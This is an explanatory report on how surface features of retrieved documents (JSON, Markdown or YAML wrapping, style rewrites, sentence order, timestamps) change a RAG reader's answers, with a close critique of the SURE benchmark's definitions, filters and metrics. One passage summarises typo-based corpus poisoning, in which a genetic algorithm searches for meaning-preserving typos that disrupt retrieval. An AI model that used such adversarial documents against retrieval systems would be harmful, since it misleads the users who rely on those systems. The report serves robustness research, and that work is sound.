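# Spurious features in retrieval-augmented generation: how formatting, style and other surface cues change a model's answers

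## How a retrieval-augmented model reads documents, and what can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes its answer with those documents in its prompt. Developers use RAG because a trained model has no access to later events or private files, and because a model is less likely to make something up when it has a relevant document to draw on. The answer should follow from the content of the documents, but sometimes it also depends on their form, such as their formatting or style.

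Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, give an example in which a model has to find the atomic number of indium. The retrieved document is a Wikipedia table of the elements in the fifth period, flattened into running text, and it contains the entry "49 In Indium". The model correctly answered 49 when the passage was in JSON, which puts curly braces around a record and quotation marks around each field. It answered 59 when the same words were in Markdown, where a hash sign marks the title, or in YAML, where plain labels stand before the title and the text. Atomic numbers in the fifth period run only from 37 to 54.

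One example chosen to illustrate the fault cannot show how common it is. To measure that, Yang and colleagues built a test framework called SURE (Spurious FeatUres Robustness Evaluation). A spurious feature is, roughly, a property of a document that should not affect the answer, because changing it leaves the relevant meaning intact.

### From question to answer

A RAG system starts with a corpus, which may be an encyclopedia, a company's files or the open web. Whole documents are often too long to handle, so developers usually cut them into chunks. Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia text split into 100-word chunks.

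When a question arrives, a component called the retriever must pick the chunks most likely to help. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, describes the standard procedure. An encoder, itself a small language model, turns the question into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same for each document. Texts with related meanings should get similar embeddings. The retriever then scores each document by how similar its embedding is to the question's. In SURE, this score is the dot product of the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the results.

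s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds). A question at (2, 1) and a document at (3, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, while a document at (1, 2) would score 4, so the first would rank higher. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring documents, where the developer chooses k. Many working systems then rank the results a second time. The pipeline described in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) has four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking of the retrieved chunks by relevance, and generation.

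In the generation step, a language model called the reader writes the answer. Yang and colleagues write its prompt as P = (I, G, Q): an instruction I, the grounding data G (the retrieved text) and the question Q. They instruct the reader to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the document, and to reply "NO-RES" if the document contains none. In the indium example, I and Q are identical in all three runs, and only the wrapping of G differs.

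Surface form can cause errors at two points in this pipeline. First, the encoder computes a document's embedding from its text, including any typos, so a change of spelling or wording can shift a good document's score and drop it out of the top k. Second, even if the document is retrieved, the reader can handle it differently because of its surface form. SURE isolates the second case because Yang and colleagues alter the document after retrieving it, so a changed answer cannot come from a changed search result.

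Tran and colleagues list newer designs such as GraphRAG, which retrieves from structured, linked knowledge; multimodal RAG, which also handles images and other media; and agentic RAG, in which the system interacts with outside resources over several steps. SURE tests the plain retrieve-then-read design.

### Tokens and attention

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. Braces, quotation marks and hash signs also become tokens. The model therefore receives different sequences for the JSON and Markdown versions of the indium passage, with the same words at different positions, although a human reader would see them as the same passage. Formatting can also make the sequence longer. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote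 one set of invented facts in several formats and measured 22 to 37 percent more tokens than in plain text.

The model combines information from different tokens through attention. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. The token's new internal representation is a weighted average of information from all of them. The model repeats this in successive layers, with several sets of weights in each. To answer the indium question from the document, it has to carry information from the "49" in the middle of a long run of numbers to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Since the weights add up to one, any weight on an extra token leaves less for the others, even if the extra token carries no meaning. Formatting can therefore alter an answer, but whether shifted attention turned 49 into 59 is a separate empirical question.

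### Kinds of documents, questions and noise

Some of the documents a retriever returns are not useful. Researchers call a retrieved document *golden* if it contains a correct answer string and a *noise document* if it does not. The table with "49 In Indium" is golden. A passage about the uses of indium in touchscreens that never gives its atomic number is a noise document, even if it is accurate and well written. The test is crude because it only looks for a string of characters, so a passage that mentioned 49 mines would also count as golden for this question.

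Golden documents are a minority even in a good retriever's results. Yang and colleagues retrieved 100 documents for each of 1,000 questions. In one part of the test set, 79,203 document pairs passed their checks, and about 13 percent of those pairs contained a correct answer.

A query is *known* if the model answers it correctly without any document, and *unknown* otherwise. The question about indium is known for a model that replies "49" without a document, but may be unknown for another model. Of the same 79,203 pairs, 38,918 involve a known query for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 36,296 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models. The distinction matters because a correct answer to a known query may come from the model's memory rather than the document.

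The word "noise" also refers to problems with the grounding data. *Explicit noise* changes the content of the data, as when a web page gives indium's atomic number as 50. *Implicit noise*, another name for spurious features, changes only the form, as when the indium passage moves from JSON to Markdown. A golden document can therefore contain a lot of implicit noise.

Explicit noise has received most of the attention, with good reason. *RbFT* (2025), a paper on training readers to withstand poor retrieval, divides it into documents that are on topic but do not answer the question, irrelevant documents, and counterfactual documents, which contain false or misleading information. Counterfactual documents did the most harm in its experiments, but even the milder on-topic kind cut accuracy to below 40 percent of its original level when every document in the prompt was of that kind. Implicit noise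 will probably look minor by comparison, but it is harder to catch because a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the Markdown version of the indium passage.

### From prompt formats to retrieved documents

Concern about formatting began with prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only the prompt's layout, such as the separators after labels, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. They kept the instruction, the worked examples and their order fixed. For each task, they computed the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus that under the worst.

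The spread averaged around 10 percentage points across tasks and models, but it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spreads remained substantial even with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions).

In one of their cases, the model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Its accuracy was 4.3 percent with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 percent without the colons. Blind guessing would score about 25 percent, so the colons pushed the model consistently towards wrong labels. Badly formatted output can't explain the gap, because the researchers scored this case by checking which of the permitted labels the model rated most probable. By contrast, *Format Sensitivity Index*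 (2026), an analysis of 140,000 responses from four models, traces much of the difference in accuracy between formats to whether a program could parse the response.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suits one model often does not suit another. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied how the effect of phrasing varies between individual examples. Across four models, the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54 percent of the variability on average, and for more than 70 percent on some tasks. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. If that holds generally, searching for one good format is partly misguided.

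The 2023 figures may not fully apply to current models. Eliav tested five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on facts about a fictional universe written as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. This is closer to RAG than Sclar and colleagues' study, because it varies the format of the source material rather than the instructions. Recall stayed near its maximum up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of context, then fell sharply, by amounts that depended on the format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats. No format was consistently best. For these models, the format of the context seems to matter little until the context gets very long, at least when the questions ask for plainly stated facts.

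Cho, Jeong and colleagues extended the question to retrieved documents in *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024). They simulated the small errors found in real-world text and used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a text, keeps the variants that do the most damage and mutates those again. Tran and colleagues cite the work as evidence that even typos that preserve meaning can disrupt retrieval. They classify it as corpus poisoning, the planting of harmful documents in a system's corpus. Searching for the most damaging typos shows that such typos exist, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary misspellings on web pages.

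Other researchers put the typos in the question. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) describes a test that replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours in 10 or 25 percent of a query's words, producing questions like "when does the cannes film festival takr place". *QE-RAG* (2025) reports that such errors lower performance across RAG methods and that correcting the query recovers some of the loss. *RARE* (2025) tests changes to both queries and documents. Its document tests include one for explicit noise, which removes the answer from a passage but keeps the style, and one for implicit noise, which keeps the answer but changes the wording by machine-translating the passage into another language and back.

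### Why retrieval is different from ordinary prompting

Sclar and colleagues accept that a product developer can reasonably choose one prompt format that works well enough and keep it. Once the developer has tested the prompt and stopped changing it, any effect that formatting details such as colons have on the model is at least constant.

That option mostly disappears with retrieved documents, because other people wrote them without considering how a language model would process them. Yang and colleagues point out that the spurious features of an ordinary prompt stay the same across queries, while those of grounding data change with every query. A question about indium may bring back a flattened table, and the next question a forum post, a press release or a page of HTML. The web may hold many golden documents for a single question, all containing the right answer but differing in style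 and layout, and the retriever's ranking determines which of them the model receives. Sadrieh's result makes this more awkward, since the example and its form change together in RAG.

The task also differs. Sclar and colleagues' main results come from tasks where the model chooses among fixed labels, whereas a RAG reader usually writes a free-form answer. Yang and colleagues warn that findings from one setting may not carry over to the other, so they ran new experiments instead of relying on the earlier results.

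A developer can still convert every document to plain text before passing it to the reader, and many do. This removes the braces and hash signs but leaves the vocabulary, sentence order, tone and typos unchanged. It can also remove headings and table structure that the reader might have used.

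## Which features of a document count as spurious

Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious features from causal ones. A causal feature directly affects a model's output, and in RAG the causal features make up the meaning of the grounding data. *Quantifying the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives as examples whether the correct answer is present, how many noise documents there are, and what those documents contain. A spurious feature occurs alongside the causal ones and correlates with the model's output, but has no causal relationship with it. The researchers count every property of a document that is independent of its meaning as spurious.

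This definition conflicts with their own experiments. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) summarizes a popular view of causation, in which one variable causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. In the indium example, changing only the format changed the model's answer. On this view, format does cause the output, and SURE measures such effects.

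The conflict arises because "output" can mean either the correct answer or the model's answer. Putting the passage in YAML affects what the model writes but not indium's atomic number. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction for classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Their tests measure how a change affects a model's prediction, while people's intuitions about which changes should be harmless come from how those changes affect the true label.

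### Learned shortcuts and unwanted sensitivity

In much of machine learning, a spurious feature is a shortcut that a model learned from its training data. Bell and Wang describe a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient before taking the image, and the token's position differs slightly between hospitals. The model learned to predict disease from the token. The token was informative in that data, but a doctor would never use it to diagnose pneumonia.

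Yang and colleagues show that the model is sensitive to changes in the input that should not alter its answer. They do not show that a shortcut learned in training explains the indium error. That would require evidence that YAML appeared together with certain answers in the model's training data.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of food reviews to show that a correlation can exist without a dependence, and a dependence without a correlation. Suppose half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and half of all reviews are positive, but reviewers tend to prefer pizza. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of that preference:

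P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

With α = 0.6, 80 percent of the pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. Yet changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review positive. Negation can change the verdict without predicting it. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the word "wasn't" alone doesn't predict the verdict, but replacing "was" with "wasn't" in "the pizza was delicious" makes the review negative.

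A correlation in the training data is not evidence that a reader model depends on it. The model may be sensitive to YAML for reasons unrelated to such correlations. Tests can also miss a learned shortcut if none of their perturbations changes the cue behind it.

Machine-learning researchers usually use the term "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common concern, in 126 papers, was that a correlation would not hold in new data. Other concerns were that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it was harmful (80), and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could fall into several of these groups. SURE's stated definition is causal, but in practice it is closest to the papers about relevance, because its designers judged that braces and hash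 signs are unrelated to the question.

### The invariance condition

Veitch and colleagues turn the idea that something "shouldn't matter" into a formal condition. Let Z be the property that an analyst considers irrelevant, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to the value z and everything else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′,

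f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

In SURE, Z could be the format, with JSON and YAML among its values. Yang and colleagues write g for a perturbation that preserves meaning, so g(G) is the altered grounding data. A function Y gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The condition that they test is then

Y(LLM(I, g(G), Q)) = Y(LLM(I, G, Q))

This condition is weaker than that of Veitch and colleagues because only the correctness of the answer has to stay the same. A reader that answers 59 for one version of the indium passage and 58 for the other satisfies this condition, since both answers are wrong. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of reasoning agents, uses an intermediate condition, requiring the two solutions to be equivalent in meaning. This allows a change from "49" to "forty-nine" but not from 59 to 58. The 2025 version of the SURE paper lists as a limitation that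 its measure misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

A reader can also be invariant without being accurate, for example by replying "NO-RES" to every question. Changing from a wrong answer to a right one would also violate invariance. Researchers therefore often pair invariance tests with sensitivity tests, as the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the answer and checks that it does. For the indium passage, a researcher could replace 49 with 50. A reader instructed to extract its answer from the document should then reply 50, even if it remembers that indium's atomic number is 49.

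### SURE's five types of surface change

SURE has five types of perturbation. The table below illustrates them on a short passage titled "Indium": "Reich and Richter discovered indium in 1863. They named it after the indigo line in its spectrum. Manufacturers now use it in touchscreens."

| Type | Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Simple | Reich and Richter found indium in 1863. They named it after the indigo line in its light. Companies now use it in touchscreens. |
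| Style | Complex | In 1863, Reich and Richter identified indium, upon which they bestowed a name derived from the indigo line of its spectrum; manufacturers presently employ the element in the fabrication of touchscreens. |
| Source | Rewritten by another model | Indium, which Reich and Richter discovered in 1863, takes its name from the indigo line in its spectrum. Manufacturers use it in touchscreens today. |
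| Source | Rewritten by the reader itself | In 1863, Reich and Richter discovered indium and named it for its indigo spectral line. Touchscreen manufacturers now use it. |
| Logic | Reversed | Manufacturers now use it in touchscreens. They named it after the indigo line in its spectrum. Reich and Richter discovered indium in 1863. |
| Logic | Shuffled | The three sentences in a random order, such as 2, 1, 3 |
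| Logic | Reordered by a model | The three sentences in the order a model finds most logical, such as 1, 3, 2 |
| Format | JSON | `{"title": "Indium", "text": "Reich and Richter discovered…"}` |
| Format | HTML | `<html lang="en"> <head> <meta charset="UTF-8"> Indium </head> <body> Reich and Richter discovered… </body> </html>` |
| Format | YAML | `Title: Indium`, then `Text: Reich and Richter discovered…` on a new line |
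| Format | Markdown | `# Indium`, then the passage on a new line |
| Metadata | Timestamp | The HTML version with an extra line, `<meta name='timestamp' content='…'>` |
| Metadata | Data source | The HTML version with an extra line, `<meta name='datasource' content='…'>` |

Yang and colleagues report results for 15 conditions from these 13 subtypes because each of the two kinds of metadata comes in two versions. The timestamp is either before or after the date when the reader's training knowledge ends, and the data source is an invented link to either Wikipedia or Twitter. "Data source" is different from "source", which refers to who wrote the wording.

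The style perturbations vary readability because it affects how easily humans can use a text. The source perturbations follow from findings that search systems favour text written by language models. Yang and colleagues vary format and metadata because web pages come in many formats and search engines often return metadata with them. The logic perturbations match their rationale less well. In the published version, Yang and colleagues justify them by noting that a RAG system may retrieve a document's chunks in any order, but the perturbations reorder the sentences inside a single chunk.

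The perturbations also differ in how much they change. The Markdown version adds one hash sign and a line break. The simple version changes several properties at once, because the model that writes it is told to use shorter sentences and basic vocabulary and to avoid technical terms and ambiguous expressions. If the answer changes, it is hard to tell which property caused it. The format templates wrap the passage as one block of text, so they do not test headings, lists or tables within it.

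### From the same meaning to the same answer

Calling these changes spurious assumes that the perturbed document means the same as the original, that the right answer depends only on the document's meaning, and that a reader should give the right answer whenever the document supports it. If all three assumptions hold, the reader should do equally well with both versions, but each assumption is open to objection.

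It is hard to say precisely when two versions of a document mean the same thing. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, note that researchers have studied paraphrase for decades without agreeing on a definition. Some require the same meaning in different words, while others accept "talking about the same situation in a different way". Bhagat and Hovy, in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, contrast strict logical equivalence with the approximate equivalence that linguists accept, which is hard to define. Few rewritten passages would be strictly equivalent to the original, and if they are only approximately equivalent, the small difference in meaning may be what changed the model's answer.

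*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,297 tests on three language models, checking whether known changes to the input had the expected effect on the output. False alarms, where a test reported a fault that was not there, remained a major challenge, which the study attributes partly to the ambiguity of language.

The objection is much weaker for formats, because every word of the passage stays in place. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar to guarantee that prompt formats were equivalent. They treated two formats as equivalent only if the same rules produced both and the labels were the same words. The grammar could capitalize "passage" but not replace it with "text". SURE's templates come close to this standard, but its rewritten passages cannot, so SURE has to check them for equivalence afterwards.

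The premise that the right answer depends only on meaning leaves out evidence from outside the text. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range, which correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phases of the moon, although neither causes the other. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but someone without a tide table could still use moonlight to predict the tides reasonably well. Similarly, the website that published a claim does not alter what the claim means, but it may indicate how carefully someone checked it. The premise holds for SURE's task, which is to extract an answer from the document provided, but it is much less secure when a user wants to know what is true.

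The main difficulty for the last premise is that a reader's ability is limited. A student might find a date in a plain paragraph but miss it in a dense academic one. We wouldn't say the student relied on a spurious feature, because the second text was harder. Some of SURE's perturbations probably also make a passage harder, especially the complex and shuffled versions. But I is the same, the answer is still there, and knowing that the text was difficult doesn't help a user who receives a wrong answer. The premise is still a standard to aim for, although falling short of it is a more serious fault when the change is a hash sign than when it is a rewrite in academic prose.

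### Hard cases

Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on the question. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have used the term for two different kinds of feature. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, but in "the differential will not grow", the word "not" is needed to judge whether the sentence contradicts another one. Researchers have called both spurious because models tend to rely on them too heavily.

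Joshi and colleagues separate the two kinds of feature by their probability of necessity, which is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature did. It is near zero for the director's name and high for "not". A model should ignore features with low necessity, but a model that ignored "not" would often be wrong. Necessity also depends on context. The title "Titanic" is usually irrelevant to whether a review is positive, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Similarly, a property of a document in RAG can be irrelevant to one question and necessary for another.

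Timestamps are the clearest example. Yang and colleagues concede in a footnote that a timestamp may be a causal feature in time-sensitive tasks, but add that their questions, from the public collection NQ-Open, are generally not time-sensitive. Zhang and Choi (2021) give reason to doubt this in *SituatedQA*, where they estimated that about 16.5 percent of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on when or where the question is asked. Time was the more common factor, affecting around 15 percent of questions in the underlying dataset. In their training sample, annotators marked 41.6 percent of questions with answers in tables as time-dependent, compared with 11.1 percent of those with answers only in paragraphs. If SURE's 1,000 questions are typical of NQ-Open, roughly 150 of them are time-sensitive.

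One of Zhang and Choi's examples is "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" The answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. A model that receives documents from both years should use their dates to choose between the names. SURE, however, pairs each question with one document at a time and asks for the answer in that document, so the model should give the name it finds, whatever the date. The time-sensitive questions therefore distort SURE's results less than one would expect from their number. They would matter much more in a system that retrieves several documents and must choose between them.

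A web domain raises a similar problem. If a Wikipedia article and a tweet give different dates for the same event, a sensible reader would consider where each came from. But if the reader has only one of them and the task is to report what it states, the domain should make no difference. In SURE, the domain is not evidence of a passage's source, because the researchers attached invented links to passages that all came from Wikipedia. Whether real readers trust some dates and domains more than others is a separate empirical question. Veitch and colleagues conclude more generally that analysts have to judge for each application whether a dependence is spurious.

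Changing the order of sentences can change what they mean. In the reversed indium passage, "they" seems to refer to the manufacturers, so a reader that names the manufacturers when asked who named indium has understood the passage correctly. Declining to answer would also be reasonable. The names Reich and Richter are still in the text, so a check for the answer string would not detect the change in meaning. Reversing the sentences should not, however, change the answer to a question about the year of the discovery.

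Order can also convey chronology without stating it. *Applying the maxims*, a set of notes on the philosophy of language, gives the example "Bo walked to his desk, sat down, and got up." Most people would infer that Bo did these things in that order, though they tend to accept the sentence as true even if he didn't. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, sets out the philosopher Paul Grice's explanation that the time order is not part of the meaning of "and", and that listeners infer it because they expect speakers to tell things in an orderly way. Philosophers call such an inference an implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from entailment, which is what must be true if the sentence is true. Two passages can therefore entail each other and still suggest different sequences of events. If a question asks what happened first and the passage gives no dates, a reader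 has good reason to answer differently when the order changes.

Layout can also carry meaning. In the flattened indium table, nothing next to the 49 marks it as an atomic number. Putting braces around this text adds no information, so the answer should not change. But restoring the rows and columns would show which element each number belongs to and what it measures, so a good reader model should do better with the restored table. Yang and colleagues mention that some RAG systems keep the original HTML to avoid losing structural information.

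A simplified passage may leave out a qualifier. Suppose a document states that a bridge opened in 1932 to rail traffic only, and the simplified version keeps just "The bridge opened in 1932." If the question is when the bridge opened to cars, the reader should reply "NO-RES" when given the original, which has no date for this. When given the simplified version, 1932 is an understandable answer, and the simplification is at fault. If the question is just when the bridge opened, both versions support the same answer. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) points out that checking only that the original implies the new version does not penalize the removal of important context. The new version must also imply the original, and SURE checks both directions.

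In all these cases, an invariance test wrongly penalizes a good reader on some questions. Testing these cases properly requires pairs of documents where the answer should change, which are hard to build. Joshi and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa-large, a language model, wrongly assumed that one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words. Its accuracy on the relevant examples was 56.2 percent in one test set and 93.6 percent in another. The harder set also required the model to understand unfamiliar grammar, which may partly explain the low score. The researchers also found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representations significantly hurt its performance. Training a reader to ignore every date, for instance, could easily make it worse at questions about current events.

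### What the taxonomy leaves out

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy, SURE, may not cover every spurious feature. It has 13 subtypes, whereas *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* collects 191 ways to change a text with a predictable effect on the output and implements 36 of them in software. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* covers changes to a problem's structure, verbosity and setting, and only the structural changes overlap much with SURE.

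Typos are an obvious omission from SURE, especially since Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on them as a study of implicit noise. SURE also omits language. A German article on indium can support the same answer as an English one, but translation may change the answer string, so SURE's check for that string would discard many valid pairs. A document's position among others in the prompt also fits the definition, because moving it usually doesn't change its meaning. SURE's experiments can't test position because they use one document at a time.

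SURE has no perturbation for length, which is its most surprising gap given the researchers' preliminary experiment. For each question, they ranked documents containing a correct answer by the probability the reader model assigned to that answer when given the document. They then compared the top- and bottom-ranked documents on five measures of surface form, using a statistic that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Token count differed most, at 0.171 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.128 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and no other measure exceeded 0.08. SURE does have two perturbations for readability, although the standard readability score showed no significant difference for the Llama model.

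The result for length may reflect other differences between the documents. All the passages were about 100 words long, so the ones with more tokens probably contained more numbers, symbols and rare names, as a flattened table does. The comparison was between different documents rather than two versions of the same one, so differences in content may also have affected the answers. To isolate length, a researcher would have to add neutral text to a document and compare the reader's answers before and after.

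## How the effect of a surface change is measured

Yang and colleagues first compared Wikipedia passages that already differed in form, and found a larger difference in token count than in any other surface measure. This comparison could not separate form from content, so in SURE they changed the form of each passage and compared the reader model's answers before and after.

### Comparing documents as they are

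Passages from one encyclopedia look much alike, and the small differences in form between them will rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. Yang and colleagues therefore needed a finer measure than correctness. Their oracle score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the correct answer when it has a particular document in its prompt:

Oracle(x, y, θ) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θ)

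Here x is the prompt, θ is the model's parameters, and yₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. Suppose a tokenizer splits "49" into "4" and "9". If the reader gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 with one document, the score is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33, or a probability of 0.72 for the whole answer. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 with another document, the score is −1.20 and the probability 0.30. The reader would probably answer 49 both times, so a test of correctness would find no difference between the documents.

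When a question had several accepted answers, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores for those answers. They used only questions with answers of fewer than five tokens, because the score measures a document's usefulness less reliably when the answer is long.

They scored the golden documents among the 100 passages retrieved for each question and kept the best and the worst, which gave two groups of 2,658 passages. As a control, they also drew two passages at random for each question. If the retriever had caused a difference between the groups, the random pairs should have shown it too.

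They compared the groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value v of a measure such as token count, the test uses F(v), the share of a group's passages at or below v. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_best(v) − F_worst(v)|, over all values v

Mistral's D of 0.171 for token count means that the two shares differed by 17.1 percentage points at some length. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution.

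| Measure | What it captures | D for Mistral-7B | D for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch score | Ease of reading, from syllables per word and words per sentence | 0.068 (p < 0.001) | 0.031 (p = 0.17) |
| Distinct-1 | Different words as a share of all words | 0.076 (p < 0.001) | 0.080 (p < 0.001) |
| Dependency tree depth | Levels of grammatical nesting in a sentence | 0.064 (p < 0.001) | 0.047 (p = 0.005) |
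| Perplexity | How unpredictable a language model finds the text | 0.072 (p < 0.001) | 0.054 (p < 0.001) |
| Token count | Length in the model's own tokens | 0.171 (p < 0.001) | 0.128 (p < 0.001) |

With groups of this size, a gap must exceed about 0.037 to be significant at the 5 percent level under the standard formula. Mistral's gaps exceed this on all five measures. Llama's gap on readability is only 0.031, and gaps between random passages were as large as 0.033. The published paper nevertheless states that the test found significant differences for all the features.

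The threshold is also low. Llama's gap of 0.047 for tree depth is significant, even though the two distributions are nearly identical. D has no sign, so the table doesn't show whether the readers did better with longer or shorter passages.

A more serious problem is that a passage can contain the answer string without supporting the answer. Yang and colleagues assumed that the documents that passed their filter had roughly the same relevant content. But for the indium question, the candidates might include a sentence that states the atomic number, the flattened table, and a passage about 49 mines. A good reader should assign the answer the highest probability with the sentence and the lowest with the passage about mines, because of their content. If clear statements also tend to use fewer tokens, the test will find a difference in token count even for a reader that is unaffected by length.

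The control group cannot rule this out, because neither random group supports the answer systematically better than the other. Ranking by oracle score separates supportive passages from unsupportive ones, so any surface feature correlated with support will also differ between the ranked groups.

### Changing one document at a time

SURE avoids this problem by comparing a passage with an altered copy of itself. Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 NQ-Open questions for it, 500 that Mistral answered correctly without any documents and 500 that it did not. Because they chose this even split, an average over all the questions does not estimate how often an ordinary user would see an answer change.

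For each question, the retriever returned 100 passages from a December 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia, giving 100,000 question-passage pairs. The researchers made an altered copy of the passage for each perturbation. They used fixed rules to produce the formats, the metadata and the reversed and shuffled sentence orders. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model than either reader, wrote the simple and complex versions and one of the two paraphrases, and also put the sentences in the "most logical" order. The reader wrote the other paraphrase.

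The reader model answers each question once with the original passage and once with the altered copy. Its temperature, which controls the randomness of each token choice, is 0.1, low enough to make the output fairly stable. A program then marks an answer as correct if it contains any of the accepted answer strings, though this rule can mark some answers wrongly.

The result also depends on which version of the passage counts as the original. In the metadata tests, the original appears to be the HTML version without the added metadata. When Mistral had a known question and a golden document, its accuracy before any change was 70.81 percent in the format tests but 65.04 percent in the metadata tests, almost the same as its 65.18 percent after the HTML perturbation. The metadata results therefore seem to measure the effect of adding a date or a link to a page already in HTML, not the combined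 effect of markup and metadata.

### What the filters can miss

A model rewriting a passage may change its meaning even when instructed not to. To remove such cases, Yang and colleagues used a two-way entailment check. A language model receives the original as a premise and the altered copy as a hypothesis, and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It then repeats this with the texts swapped. The pair stays in the test set only if both labels are "entailment".

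The researchers chose a general language model for this because the two passages together were sometimes too long for smaller specialized models. They cite work on detecting hallucinations by Farquhar and colleagues, in which human annotation showed that a language model did about as well as a specialized one. That work is reasonable support for the method, but it did not check the SURE pairs.

The prompt weakens the check by having the model answer "entailment" if the two passages are paraphrases, which is a looser and symmetrical standard. A strict check would reject the simplified bridge passage that left out "to rail traffic only", but a model checking for paraphrases might accept it in both directions.

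The check also treats all parts of a passage alike. It can miss a changed qualifier in the one clause that the question depends on when the rest of a 100-word passage matches, and it may reject a harmless pair because an irrelevant sentence changed. In *When Knowledge Changes*, a study of how RAG systems respond to altered documents, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) instead have a language model judge whether the evidence needed for the particular question is still intact. This narrower criterion is closer to what the definition of a spurious feature requires, though it still relies on a model's judgement.

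SURE's other filter is a string check. Yang and colleagues discard the pair if rewriting removes the answer string from a golden document, and they discard a noise document if rewriting adds one. The check is meant to prevent false alarms. For example, if rewriting shortens "President Roosevelt" to "Roosevelt", a reader model that faithfully copies the shorter name could be marked wrong.

A passage can still contain the answer string without giving the answer, as the reversed indium passage showed. The check can also be too strict, since it would reject a passage in which "49" was changed to "forty-nine".

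Together, the filters removed many more style rewrites than format changes. Of the 100,000 combinations, 79,203 remained for style and 98,714 for format. Golden documents were affected most. In the published counts for Mistral, the style set has about 32 percent fewer pairs with golden documents than the format set (10,359 against 15,178), and about 18 percent fewer with noise documents. A likely reason is that a rewritten golden document has to keep an exact string, while a rewritten noise document only has to avoid gaining one.

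The remaining pairs are therefore not a random sample of rewrites. They probably include too many light rewrites, which would make readers look more robust to style than they are. The original passages also seem slightly easier in the style set than in the format set. On known questions with golden documents, Mistral's accuracy before any change was 73.02 percent in the style set and 70.81 percent in the format set. Comparing the effects of style and format therefore also involves comparing different passages.

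### Wins, losses and accuracy

With Y again standing for correctness (1 or 0), Yang and colleagues subtract the result after the change from the result before it:

C = Y(before) − Y(after)

C is 1 when a right answer becomes wrong, −1 when a wrong answer becomes right, and 0 when correctness stays the same. The lose rate (LR) is the share of pairs with C = 1, the win rate (WR) is the share with C = −1, and the robustness rate (RR) is the share with C = 0. Every pair falls into exactly one of these groups, so

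RR = 1 − WR − LR

The change in accuracy follows from the same counts. Losses remove correct answers and wins add them:

new accuracy = old accuracy − LR + WR

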